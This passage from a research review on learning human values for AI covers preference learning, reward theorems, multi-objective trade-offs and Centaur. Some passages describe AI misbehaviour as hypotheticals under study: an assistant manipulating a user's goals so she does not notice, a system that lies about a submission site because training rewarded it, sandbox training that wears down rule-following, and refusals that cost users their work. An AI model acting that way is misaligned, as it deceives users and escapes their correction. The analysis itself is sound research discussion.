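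There is some evidence that typical cases are better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes experiments by Chan and colleagues, who built several known human biases into their models. Wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Developers could test any method in a similar way, by simulating people with known values and realistic biases and checking whether the method recovers those values. It would be unsafe to rely on a method that failed, and even a method that passed might not work for biases that weren't simulated.

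### When the reason for an answer is hidden

Another problem with RLHF is that the reward model's training data records which answer a rater chose but usually not why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a person's answer but is missing from the model's data "hidden context". It might be the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

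Suppose the applicant can submit ten, nine or eight pages. On 60% of nights she has nothing on the next morning, and she prefers ten pages to nine and nine to eight. On the other 40% she has to teach early, so she prefers nine to eight and eight to ten. An assistant that can't see her calendar asks her to compare the plans two at a time:

| Plan | Wins against ten pages | Wins against nine pages | Wins against eight pages | Average |
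|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Nine pages | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Eight pages | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by the average rate at which each one beats the others (the last column), a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. The assistant will therefore put nine pages first, although on most nights she would rather submit ten. If it had never asked about the eight-page plan, it would have put ten pages first. So what it learns about her depends partly on which options the developer included.

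Nine pages may still be a reasonable compromise, depending on how much the extra page matters to her on free nights and how bad a short sleep is before teaching. Comparisons don't record how much either matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, for this reason, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover how much each option is worth to people on average. The problem goes away in some cases, such as when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option.

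The problem can be serious when the hidden context is who is answering. In one example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot by asking students whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the students are well off and each lose 1 point of benefit by having to read about it, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. Including the information would give students an average gain of 3.2 points, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because four in five students prefer not to see it. Taking the strength of preferences into account, however, could let a few people with extreme preferences decide for everybody.

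Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They trained it on responses that raters had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, without labels showing which. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the same data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One version of their model did so 32% of the time, but only 13% once they penalised answers with a wide range of scores. It was about as accurate at judging helpfulness as the standard model (66% against 68%).

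A developer can infer from a wide range of scores that something unseen is affecting the answers, but not what it is. The method is therefore more useful for checking a system than for learning what people value. A developer who found a wide range for Pell Grant answers would still have to ask the students why they disagreed.

### Supplying or learning a model of error

The most direct response to these results is to give the machine a model of how people err. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for people who care too much about the immediate future. Psychologists often describe such people with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *V* that arrives after a delay *D* is now worth *V*/(1 + *kD*).

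Suppose another page is worth 6 points to the applicant when she writes it at midnight, being rested is worth 10 points at eight the next morning, and *k* is 0.1 per hour. At noon, the page is worth 2.7 points to her and being rested is worth 3.3, so she plans to go to bed. At midnight, the page is worth 6 points and being rested is worth 5.6, so she keeps writing. A method that uses this formula can infer from both choices that she values being rested at 10 points and the page at 6. A method that assumes a constant discount rate can explain her change of mind only as noise.

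But we can't tell from the formula which of her choices was the mistake. Most people would side with the noon plan, and they may be right, but that is a normative assumption. The method also needs a value of *k* for her, and researchers' estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

A list of known biases will also leave out any that psychologists haven't discovered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general principle, that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. This principle would predict some mistakes missing from such a list. Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult to apply, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

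Shah and colleagues tried to have the machine learn people's biases from data, separately from their values. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that this has significant practical difficulties. One way to learn biases separately is to observe people in tasks where researchers already know the goal, for instance because they pay people to pursue it. This assumes that people err in the same way when nobody has set the goal.

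Language models may already have learned many of the assumptions that people share, since people constantly write about what others want and where they went wrong. The theorem doesn't rule this out. But a developer who relies on these shared assumptions is treating them as correct, and people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked.

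### A machine that stays uncertain

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes three principles for building machines: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them by observing people's choices (summarised in Sarma, 2017, *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*). Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask people before doing anything drastic.

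This is an advantage over a machine that is sure of a wrong answer, but it lasts only if the machine stays uncertain about the right things. Suppose an assistant assigns equal probability to *w* being one-third or 1, and assumes that β is 1. The applicant's true *w* is 1, so the short plan is better for her, but she takes the long plan out of habit. Each time she does, the assistant's odds in favour of one-third rise by a factor of about 2.7. After five nights, it assigns a probability of more than 99% to one-third and has little reason to ask her.

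The AI could protect itself by staying uncertain about her mistakes too, but then it may never learn enough to act. If it gives equal weight to her values and their opposite, every action has an expected value of zero. Asking her directly doesn't remove the problem, because her answer also comes from a decision procedure that can err. The experiments with bets also suggest different questions would produce different values of *w*. Russell's approach therefore still depends on knowing when people's choices and answers are good evidence of what they value.

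### Changing the target

Other researchers would rather not align AI with people's present preferences. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", a very capable AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and resolve their disagreements where it could. Sarma points out that people wouldn't need to agree about everything. For example, two people who each want an apple conflict only if there aren't enough apples for both.

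Yudkowsky's proposal deals with mistakes that come from ignorance or haste, but it needs more knowledge of human decision-making than any other reply. The system has to start from the applicant's present values, which by the theorem it can't infer from her behaviour alone, and then predict how she would revise them. It also needs a rule for telling improvements from other changes. If reading one set of true stories first would make her value her career more, and reading another set first would make her value her health more, somebody has to decide which order the system should use.

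Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment for more basic reasons. They argue that people make systematic errors as well as random ones, and they doubt that people can rank every option when their values are hard to compare. They also don't think a rational agent has to maximise expected utility. Even if it did, the theory wouldn't determine which preferences are acceptable. A person's preferences also change over time and between situations, so matching them gives a general assistant no stable target. They accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to measure everything on one scale.

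For everything else, they would align AI systems with norms that suit each system's social role and that the people affected would negotiate. An assistant would aim to be a good assistant. It might tell the applicant how much sleep she will lose on the long plan, help with whichever plan she chooses, and never lie to her about the submission site, all without knowing *w*. Developers would need to know less about her individual biases and more about which norms people would agree to and what people mean by words like "helpful" and "respectful". To follow a norm such as "respect her considered decisions", the assistant would still need to recognise which of her decisions are considered.

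The 2026 paper *Position* objects that negotiations can go wrong too, because people who accept bribery, for example, might agree on norms that permit it. The paper proposes four commitments. Competence is the goal, and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a system may pursue it. Developers would test accuracy by comparing a system's forecasts with what happens, and honesty by checking whether the confidence it expresses matches its internal probabilities. They would judge competence by results, such as whether a business plan works, instead of by raters' approval.

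These limits are not open to trade-offs. A system judged only by the applicant's health could learn to tell her that the submission site is down, but under the paper's proposal, no benefit to her can justify that lie. The system still has to know whether she is trying to win the grant or protect her health, because her goal determines which results count. *Position* treats a choice between contested goals as a legitimate difference in values, so its limits don't determine *w*.

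### Following intent and accepting correction

Paul Christiano has argued that an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it sometimes misunderstands what that is. If the system also lets people correct it, they can fix its misunderstandings over time. Burns and colleagues' plan for a safe AI researcher likewise doesn't depend on first working out what humans value.

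This is the strongest reply for most of what assistants do today. The theorem concerns a person's complete reward function, which an assistant doesn't need to know to help finish a draft. The applicant can ask for ten pages, see that the assistant has misunderstood the funder's rules, and tell it to start again. The assistant does have to understand her request, but people write enough requests and explanations for a language model to learn what they usually mean.

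Correction works only if people notice what needs correcting, and the experiments on choice blindness suggest that they often don't. A user may accept a subtle change to her goals if the assistant presents it as her own idea. To rely on correction, developers need to know which mistakes people catch, and how tiredness, trust and fluent explanations affect whether they catch them. People also need to catch mistakes in time, which is less likely for a mistake about a five-year job than for one in a draft.

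People's corrections can also conflict. At noon the applicant might tell the assistant not to let her work past midnight, and at midnight tell it to let her carry on. If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, she can't use it to keep a commitment. If it follows the earlier one, it may stop her from responding to something she has just learned, such as a new requirement from the funder. The assistant could ask her at noon what it should do if she changes her mind, and ask at midnight whether anything has changed.

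## Mathematical results on combining several values in one objective

Suppose an assistant knew exactly how well every plan would serve each of a person's values. It would still need a rule for choosing when the best plan for one value is bad for another. The most common rule is to score each plan on each value, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results, as in one of the mother's ways of comparing her three job offers. Some of people's choices don't fit this rule whatever the weights, and mathematicians have worked out fairly precisely when a single number for each plan is enough to represent a person's choices.

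### A compromise that no weights select

Say the assistant plans the mother's weekends and can follow one of three policies, a policy being a rule for what to do in each situation. It scores each policy on her career and on her time with her son:

| Policy | Career | Son | Total if career has weight 0.3 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work all weekend | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
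| Split each day | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spend it with her son | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Splitting the day scores less than 5 on each value because she loses hours travelling between home and the office. All three policies are on the Pareto front, meaning none can be improved on one objective without doing worse on the other.

Scalarisation means combining several scores into one. If her career has weight λ and her son has weight 1 − λ, putting her career first totals 10λ, putting her son first totals 10(1 − λ), and the split totals 4. Either 10λ or 10(1 − λ) is always at least 5, so the split never wins. If the split scored 6 on each value, it would win for λ between 0.4 and 0.6. Because it scores only 4 on each, it lies in a dent in the Pareto front, and no choice of weights can select it.

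If the mother prefers the split, a developer who assumes a weighted sum has to treat her choice as a mistake. But multiplying the two scores gives a single number that fits her choice, since the split gets 16 and the other policies get 0. So her choice is compatible with using a single number, as long as that number isn't a fixed weighted sum.

### Average scores and single outcomes

The assistant could also toss a coin each weekend to decide whether to work all weekend or spend it all with her son. Over many weekends, her career and her son would each average 5, more than either gets when she splits the weekend, but each weekend one of them would get nothing.

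When the assistant multiplies the scores, which option scores higher now depends on whether it averages before or after multiplying. If it averages first, the coin scores 25 and the split 16. If it multiplies the scores for each weekend and then averages, the coin scores 0 and the split still scores 16.

Which order is right depends on whether good weekends make up for bad ones. A boy who has his mother to himself for 26 weekends a year might be happier than one who gets half of her attention on all 52. But if his mother tosses a coin to decide whether to take a job abroad for five years, there is only one toss, so no later outcome can make up for a bad one. The same problem arises when averaging across people. An assistant with a million users could look balanced in a developer's averages while neglecting one important value for each user.

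### The dispute over a single reward

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in "Reward is enough" that maximising a single reward could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. They imagined an agent that gets a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually build a pebble-collecting corporation.

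Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that this agent closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They also disputed the claim that one reward can represent everything an agent has to balance. Silver and colleagues had acknowledged that agents can have several objectives, but wrote that a single reward can "represent weighted combinations of objectives". They considered methods that keep objectives separate to be solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues think the single reward is the special case, because methods for lists of rewards also work when the list has only one entry.

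One of their arguments relies on the dent in the Pareto front. Another is that no single number can represent a lexicographic priority, a rule under which no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. Whether this is true depends on the scale. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the total 11 × son + career follows the rule, because one point for the son adds 11 and career can add at most 10. If scores can be any number from 0 to 10, a lead of 0.1 for the son adds only 1.1, and a two-point lead in career outweighs it. A larger weight on the son would still fail when his lead is small enough.

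Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate signals for hunger, thirst and pain, and the way they trade these off changes with their needs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single reward can also produce changing trade-offs if it depends on the state of the body, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of bodily needs.

Their practical arguments are stronger. Suppose a system has learned only from totals in which the mother's career had a weight of 0.7. It has a total of 7 for working all weekend and 3 for being with her son, but no record of which value the points came from. If she decides that her son should come first, it has to learn again. A system that keeps separate scores can prepare policies for other weights while following the current one, and then switch almost immediately. Its scores can also show that a plan sacrificed ten points of time with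 her son, whereas a single reward can show only that the plan scored highest.

Separate scores can also reveal an unfamiliar conflict. In one of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system that scores animal safety separately could detect that it has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, and then call a person or shut down.

They concede that an agent with one reward might develop several objectives of its own, as evolution, which selected only for reproduction, produced animals with many drives. But a developer would then have to find out what those objectives were, and it is easier to specify them from the start.

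### When one number is enough

The mathematical results separate two questions that this dispute tends to mix up. The first is whether we can rank complete outcomes, such as the mother's whole year, by giving each one a single number. The second is whether that number can be split into rewards that a system receives at each step.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem answers the question about complete outcomes. A person's preferences, including her preferences between gambles, fit a utility function whose average she maximises if and only if they obey completeness (she can rank every pair of options) and three other axioms:

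- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to one between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

Multiplying the scores for each weekend fits these axioms because it gives each outcome a number. Requiring a minimum average score violates the independence axiom. Suppose the mother wants the best possible career score on condition that her son averages at least 4. She prefers the split to working all weekend, which leaves him with 0. Now suppose she must choose between two coin flips, one between the split and a weekend with her son, and the other between working all weekend and a weekend with her son. The first averages 2 for career and 7 for her son, and the second averages 5 for each. Both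 meet the condition, so she prefers the second for its higher career average, even though she preferred the split to working all weekend.

Her preferences also violate continuity. She prefers the split to a weekend with her son, and a weekend with her son to working. But any gamble between the split and working, even with a 1% chance of working, brings her son's average below 4, so she considers it worse than the weekend with him. No odds make her indifferent between the gamble and that weekend. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that constraints can conflict with both axioms.

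They then turn to rewards collected step by step. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the system's latest experience. Bowling and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences exactly when the preferences obey the four axioms and one more. With the fifth axiom, the utility of a history can be built up as

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

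Here *t* is a step, *h* is everything that follows it, *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step, and γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, sets how much the later rewards count. Putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference in their value, but can't change which is better.

People's wishes often break the fifth axiom. Suppose the mother wants to work late on either Tuesday or Thursday and be home on the other evening, and doesn't mind which. For both schedules to earn the highest total, being home on Thursday must earn at least as much as working late if she worked late on Tuesday, and no more than working late if she was home on Tuesday. If Thursday's reward doesn't depend on what she did on Tuesday, the two options must therefore earn the same. The same reasoning applies to Tuesday, so working late on both evenings earns as much as the balance she wanted.

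Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that tasks like this exist for three ways of specifying what a person wants: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of events. They also provide algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does. Telling the system on Thursday what happened on Tuesday easily solves the mother's problem, because the system can then earn a reward for doing the other thing. A system that remembers enough can overcome many of these limits, but remembering everything that might matter is impractical.

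Memory doesn't help with another of their examples, in which a person cares what a policy would do in situations that never arise. A developer might want an assistant that would never lie about the submission site, even if it never has a reason to. Two assistants that differ only in this respect would receive the same rewards. Bowling and colleagues exclude such wishes by assuming that goals concern what actually happens. That definition is reasonable, but it leaves out some things people care about, such as whether a friend would lie to them.

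*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that even when preferences don't depend on the past, adding up rewards may not be enough to represent them, and a step may also need to change how much all later rewards count. It warns that IRL may give inadequate results for people whose preferences can't be represented by summed rewards. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions for when a Markovian reward can express three kinds of task: balancing several objectives, avoiding risk, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the system could do, such as always keeping a way to undo its last action.

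These theorems are about exact representation, so a reward that doesn't capture every wish may still work well for a narrow task. Bowling and colleagues also answer the objection that people break the axioms all the time, arguing that people's goals can be consistent even if their behaviour isn't. But this is little help to a developer who can observe only the behaviour.

### What a system would need to weigh goals as people do

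The studies of people suggest that a fixed weighted sum leaves out at least six things. Formal methods exist for all six, but each has its own problems.

People refuse to trade away some priorities, as a mother would refuse any sum of money to give up her son. A large penalty doesn't capture this. If breaking a promise carries a penalty of 1,000 points, a system that maximizes its total score will break the promise to complete a task worth 1,001. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object to weighted sums because a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another. They recommend lexicographic priorities or fixed constraints where a priority is absolute.

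A pure lexicographic rule goes too far, however, because exact ties are rare on a fine scale, so the lower objective hardly ever counts. An assistant that put the son first would sacrifice the mother's whole career to raise his score from 9.99 to 10. A threshold works better. If the son must get at least 4 every weekend, and the assistant then maximises the mother's career, it picks the split, which no weighted sum could do. But under this rule 3.9 is a failure and 4 is no worse than 10. Uncertainty also makes a threshold harder to apply, because nearly every plan has some chance of falling short. A system that minimised the risk to her son before considering anything else would never let her drive him to school, so someone has to decide how much risk it should accept.

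People also have setpoints, such as the eight hours' sleep in the earlier example. A developer can subtract the squared distance from each setpoint, but the total is still one number, so the assistant can let one need go badly wrong if enough others improve. The result also depends on whether the system averages before or after it measures the gaps. A night of four hours and a night of twelve average eight, so averaging first gives no penalty, although each night misses by four hours.

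Another method uses a theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1956, which Paxton (2026) describes in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*. A player facing an opponent receives several scores each round and wants their running averages to end up inside a target range. After each round, she finds the point in the range closest to her current averages and plays to push them towards it. If she can always push them in that direction, whatever her opponent does, the averages approach the range. The upper limit on their distance from the range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

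An assistant could use this theorem to keep the scores for the mother's career and for her son both averaging at least 4, without anyone choosing weights. But the guarantee covers only the averages, not the scores on any particular weekend, so alternating between whole weekends of work and whole weekends with her son would satisfy it.

The weights change with need and context, as the value of another hour's sleep does for the grant applicant. A developer can handle this by making the reward depend on the applicant's current state, if someone knows which features of that state matter. The reward must also fall when her state gets worse. If the assistant is rewarded when she catches up on sleep but not penalized when she stays up, it will do best by keeping her tired. Keramati and Gutkin's formula avoids this because the penalty for moving away from a setpoint equals the reward for moving back.

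Many human goals matter only because they serve other goals. Suppose an evening with her son is worth 10 to the mother, and leaving work at five raises the chance of one from 20% to 90%. Leaving at five is then worth 7, but it is worth nothing in the week he is at summer camp. A system can recalculate this each time from the broader goal, but that is slow, and "be a good parent" is hard to score. Vamplew and colleagues point out that giving a subgoal its own reward can speed up learning, much as taste rewards an animal long before the food benefits it. However, a system with such a reward may keep sending her home at five even when her son is away.

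Sometimes neither of two options seems better, yet they don't seem equal either. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options can be on a par, a fourth way for options to compare besides better, worse and equal. Suppose the mother can't rank a research job against a teaching job. If they were equally good, an extra 200 a year would make the research job better, but it probably wouldn't. Chang also argues that such jobs can still be compared. A terrible teaching job would clearly be worse than the research job. One could improve it in small steps until it matched the real offer, and she finds it implausible that a single small step would make the two jobs impossible to compare. The philosopher John Broome thinks that "better" is vague in these cases.

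Anyone who accepts parity has to give up completeness, and with it the utility function. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if every goal has to be expressed as a reward, nobody can give a system a goal that involves incomparable options. A developer can instead use a range of weights and let the system prefer an option only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. As the weight on career rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the score for working all weekend rises from 4.5 to 5.5, and the score for a weekend with her son falls from 5.5 to 4.5. Neither option scores higher across the whole range, even if the career score is raised from 10 to 10.5. The split still scores lower than both at every weight in the range.

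If the assistant picks freely whenever neither option ranks higher, it could swap the research job with the extra 200 for the teaching job, then swap that for the research job without the extra 200, leaving her worse off. It can avoid this by remembering what it has already turned down. It is harder for the assistant to tell whether she has no exact weight or has one it hasn't discovered, because the range looks the same in both cases. If she has an exact weight, the assistant should ask more questions, but if the jobs really are on a par, more questions won't help and she has to decide. Chang thinks people can settle such choices by committing themselves to one option, which an assistant can't do for them.

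Finally, people's objectives change. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which a system works out the best policy for every set of weights and follows one of those policies. An overseer then reviews the results and adjusts the weights or adds an objective. This works well for changes among objectives that the system already scores, but the system would not have accounted for the mother's new wish to sew a costume with her son every year until somebody added it. The overseer also can't tell from the review whether she changed her mind after reflection or because the assistant talked her into something easier to provide.

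### Learning the trade-off from what is rewarded

All these methods need someone to supply weights, thresholds or ranges. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, draft dated November 2026) studies whether a system could instead learn the trade-offs from the rewards in its environment. In the paper's model, many copies of an assistant face the same request at once, such as a request to send someone a document. Each copy can complete the task by sending the document or follow a rule of conduct by withholding it. One of these choices then turns out to be right for every copy. Each copy that chose it leaves *m* copies in the next generation, and the others disappear.

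Suppose sending is right 80% of the time. A single copy does best if it always sends. But if all copies always send, the whole population disappears the first time they should have withheld. If a share *f* of them sends, the population grows in the long run at the rate

$$\log m + 0.8 \log f + 0.2 \log(1-f)$$

which is highest when *f* is 0.8. The population then multiplies by about 0.61*m* per generation, compared with 0.5*m* if half of the copies send. Yet each copy is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if it always sends.

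Averages and single outcomes conflict here too. The mixture is best for the population, but a user who deals with one copy gets a wrong answer 32% of the time instead of 20%. An assistant that asked whether the recipient may see the document would serve her better than either, but the model doesn't allow asking.

The 80/20 split also depends on strong assumptions. Brennan and colleagues calculate that always sending is best if each copy faces its own user's judgement. If a copy that wrongly withholds still leaves half as many descendants as one that chose correctly, always withholding is best when sending is right at most half the time. Few customers would delete an assistant over one refusal, so the split is a poor target for a developer. The model is more useful for comparing fixed weights with learned trade-offs.

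With fixed weights, the chance of sending depends on how much is at stake for the task ($u_T$) and for the rule ($u_C$):

$$P(\text{send}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\theta_C u_C - \theta_T u_T)}$$

Brennan and colleagues simulated 144 situations with stakes up to 3. People sometimes rewarded sending the document when the stake for the rule was below 2, but never when it was 2 or more. The best weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. With these weights, a sufficiently urgent request can get the document sent even when the stake for the rule is 2.5, where people never want it sent. The chance of sending it is 0.5% at a task stake of 1, 29% at 3 and over 99% at 6. Setting the task weight to zero prevents this, but then the chance of sending never exceeds 50%, even where people nearly always want the document sent.

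If a situation has come up *n* times and sending was right *k* of those times, the learned policy has the assistant send with probability (1 + *k*)/(2 + *n*). If sending was wrong all 139 times, for example, the probability is 0.7%, however urgent the request. After 20,000 generations, this policy had lost about a fifteenth as much growth as the best fixed weights. But it took about 1,260 generations to overtake them, and in a new situation the assistant sends half the time.

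The result doesn't settle the dispute over a single reward, because Brennan and colleagues show that the learned policy can also work with one score per action. The policy's advantage comes from learning each situation separately, which a system with a single score can also do.

### How later training undoes good conduct

A developer may later train the assistant in a test environment, or sandbox, where an automatic scorer checks only whether it completed the task. Each occasion there counts in favour of sending. If the assistant has learned from 100 occasions to withhold a document, it takes another 100 in the sandbox before it sends the document at least half the time. But if somebody checks one copy of the assistant on each sandbox occasion, at least one violation is more likely than not after only 12. If the assistant has learned from 1,000 occasions to withhold, this takes 37 sandbox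 occasions, because the delay grows only with the square root of the number of earlier occasions. With 100 copies running after the same 1,000 occasions, it would take about four.

These figures assume an assistant that never forgets. If each new occasion instead moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever was just rewarded, its behaviour reverses within seven occasions in the sandbox, however long it had behaved well before.

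A prohibition can't be undone this way, but it also can't be corrected. Brennan and colleagues treat it as the extreme case of a strong starting assumption. They give the assistant a number of imaginary occasions on which withholding was right and let it learn from there. The table covers 139 real occasions:

| Imaginary occasions in favour of withholding | Expected violations by one copy, if sending is always wrong | Chance that 100 copies never violate, if sending is always wrong | Chance that 100 copies survive, if sending is right 5% of the time |
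|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | under 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.87 | under 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

If one violation would end the whole deployment and the developer is sure of the rule, a prohibition is clearly better. If the developer is wrong about the rule, the strongest assumptions do about as badly as the prohibition, as the last column shows. That column is again calculated as if copies disappear when they wrongly refuse, so it exaggerates the harm from most mistaken rules. For ordinary assistants, a mistaken refusal is more likely to annoy a user than to end the deployment.

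### Tests on small neural networks

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the same 144 situations. Some learned to predict whether sending would be right. Others learned to repeat actions that had earned a reward, using a standard reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE. One version of each kind kept revisiting its whole history during training, and the other used only the latest observation.

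Only the predicting network that revisited its history made trade-offs close to people's. The REINFORCE networks moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often, which suits a single user but wipes out the population in this model.

In the sandbox, memory accounted for most of the difference between the networks. The predicting network with a full history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 occasions per situation, while the version without one broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four. The REINFORCE network with a full history withheld throughout, while the one without was sending every time after ten occasions. These are simple networks with two inputs. Brennan and colleagues have proposed a similar experiment on a language model but have not run it.

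Their model suggests that developers could test any assistant by keeping the rule and its importance the same while making the task more and more valuable. If violations increase, the assistant will break the rule when the task is valuable enough. When the researchers ran this test with a task stake of 6, twice the highest in training, the ordinary predicting networks sent the document 8% to 9% of the time. The REINFORCE network with a full history sent it 69% of the time, and the one without a full history sent it 83% of the time. Both REINFORCE networks had withheld it every time at the stakes used in training, so a developer who tested no higher would have found nothing wrong.

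## Experiments with AI systems trained on human values

Predicting what the grant applicant will do tonight doesn't require a theory of why she does it. Some researchers have therefore trained neural networks on large records of human choices and writing, then tested how much the networks have learned about people.

### Centaur and the limits of prediction

The most ambitious of these networks is Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presents it as a step towards a single model of the whole human mind. Most models in cognitive science cover one kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan.

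Binz and colleagues described 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language and trained a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict what each participant chose. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the data included more than 10 million decisions by 60,000 people and that the trained model, Centaur, was up to 64% accurate. Centaur predicted responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to the commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory*.

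One of the experiments, the two-step task, separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was last rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports an average prediction error of 0.51 for Centaur on this task. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 60% to the option the person chose, compared with 50% for guessing between the two options. When Centaur made the choices itself, it also produced a humanlike mix of planning and repeating.

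That success doesn't seem to be general. Musslick (2025) reviewed what a simulated participant has to do and concluded that Centaur predicts people accurately but generates behaviour that systematically diverges from theirs. Both can be true because predicting is easier than simulating. A model that predicts a person's fiftieth choice can use her first forty-nine, whereas a simulated participant has to continue from its own earlier choices, so its errors can build up.

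A model can also predict well while using little information from the task. If the grant applicant takes the ten-page plan on 73% of nights, a model that always predicts the ten-page plan is right 73% of the time without using any information about sleep or grants. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises this kind of concern. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) argue that Centaur's basic limitation is in understanding instructions. They reportedly replaced the task with "Please choose option A", and Centaur kept giving the answers it had learned in training.

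Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind at all. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that the same method could fit data from any domain, including data humans didn't produce, so a good fit is weak evidence about how people think.

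Even perfect prediction would leave a problem for a developer who wants to serve people rather than explain them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that knowing everything a person would do isn't enough to separate that person's values from their mistakes. A perfect model of the student who priced Bet A above Bet B and then chose Bet B would predict both answers, but the developer still wouldn't know which one to act on.

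Prediction is still useful for other purposes. A developer could test an assistant on simulated users before releasing it, provided the simulation is accurate for the relevant behaviour. An assistant could also warn the applicant at noon that she will probably still be typing at midnight.

### Simulated people and their values

Answers to questions about values are closer to what a developer needs than choices in laboratory games are. Yehudai and colleagues, whose prompted language models reproduced Schwartz's circle of values, also tried to simulate a whole population. Their best mixture gave 47% of the simulated people a dominant value, in the proportions found among humans, and left the other 53% with no value prompt. Across seven models, this mixture averaged 83 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the human circle, compared with 79 for an equal mix of the ten values.

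The models were less accurate about how values relate to behaviour. For each simulated population, the researchers calculated how strongly each value was associated with each behaviour, such as giving to a particular charity, and compared the pattern with human studies. When the prompt named the dominant value, the simulated and human patterns had an average correlation of 0.59. When the model instead worked from a completed values questionnaire, much as an assistant learns about a user from her answers, the correlation was 0.42, although some models did better.

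These results describe populations, and a model could match them with stereotypes. It may have learned from its training text that people who value tradition tend to give to religious charities, without being able to predict whether a particular traditional person will. Schwartz's theory is also widely published, so the models' training text may have described the pattern they reproduced.

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tested whether a profile of values helps a model predict opinions. They estimated the profiles from text, then had models answer survey questions with the profile as a guide. In one of their best cases, the profile raised a model's accuracy for groups defined by religion from 44.5% to 57.4%, though the model was still wrong more than 40% of the time.

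The kidney studies showed that people's answers aren't fully consistent, so we shouldn't expect a model to predict them with 100% accuracy. A fairer test would compare the model's accuracy with how well a person's answers on one day predict their answers on another.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already made part of the alignment problem easier. Alignment theorists had long worried that nobody could specify human values well enough for a machine to pursue them. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can, and that developers could query it at any time.

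Eliezer Yudkowsky and other theorists replied that they had always expected a capable AI system to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. A system can correctly predict that people would object to a lie and still tell it, if its training rewarded lying. Barnett answered that he wasn't confusing understanding with caring. He claimed that developers now had a system that could judge outcomes, and that they could use its judgments to train other systems.

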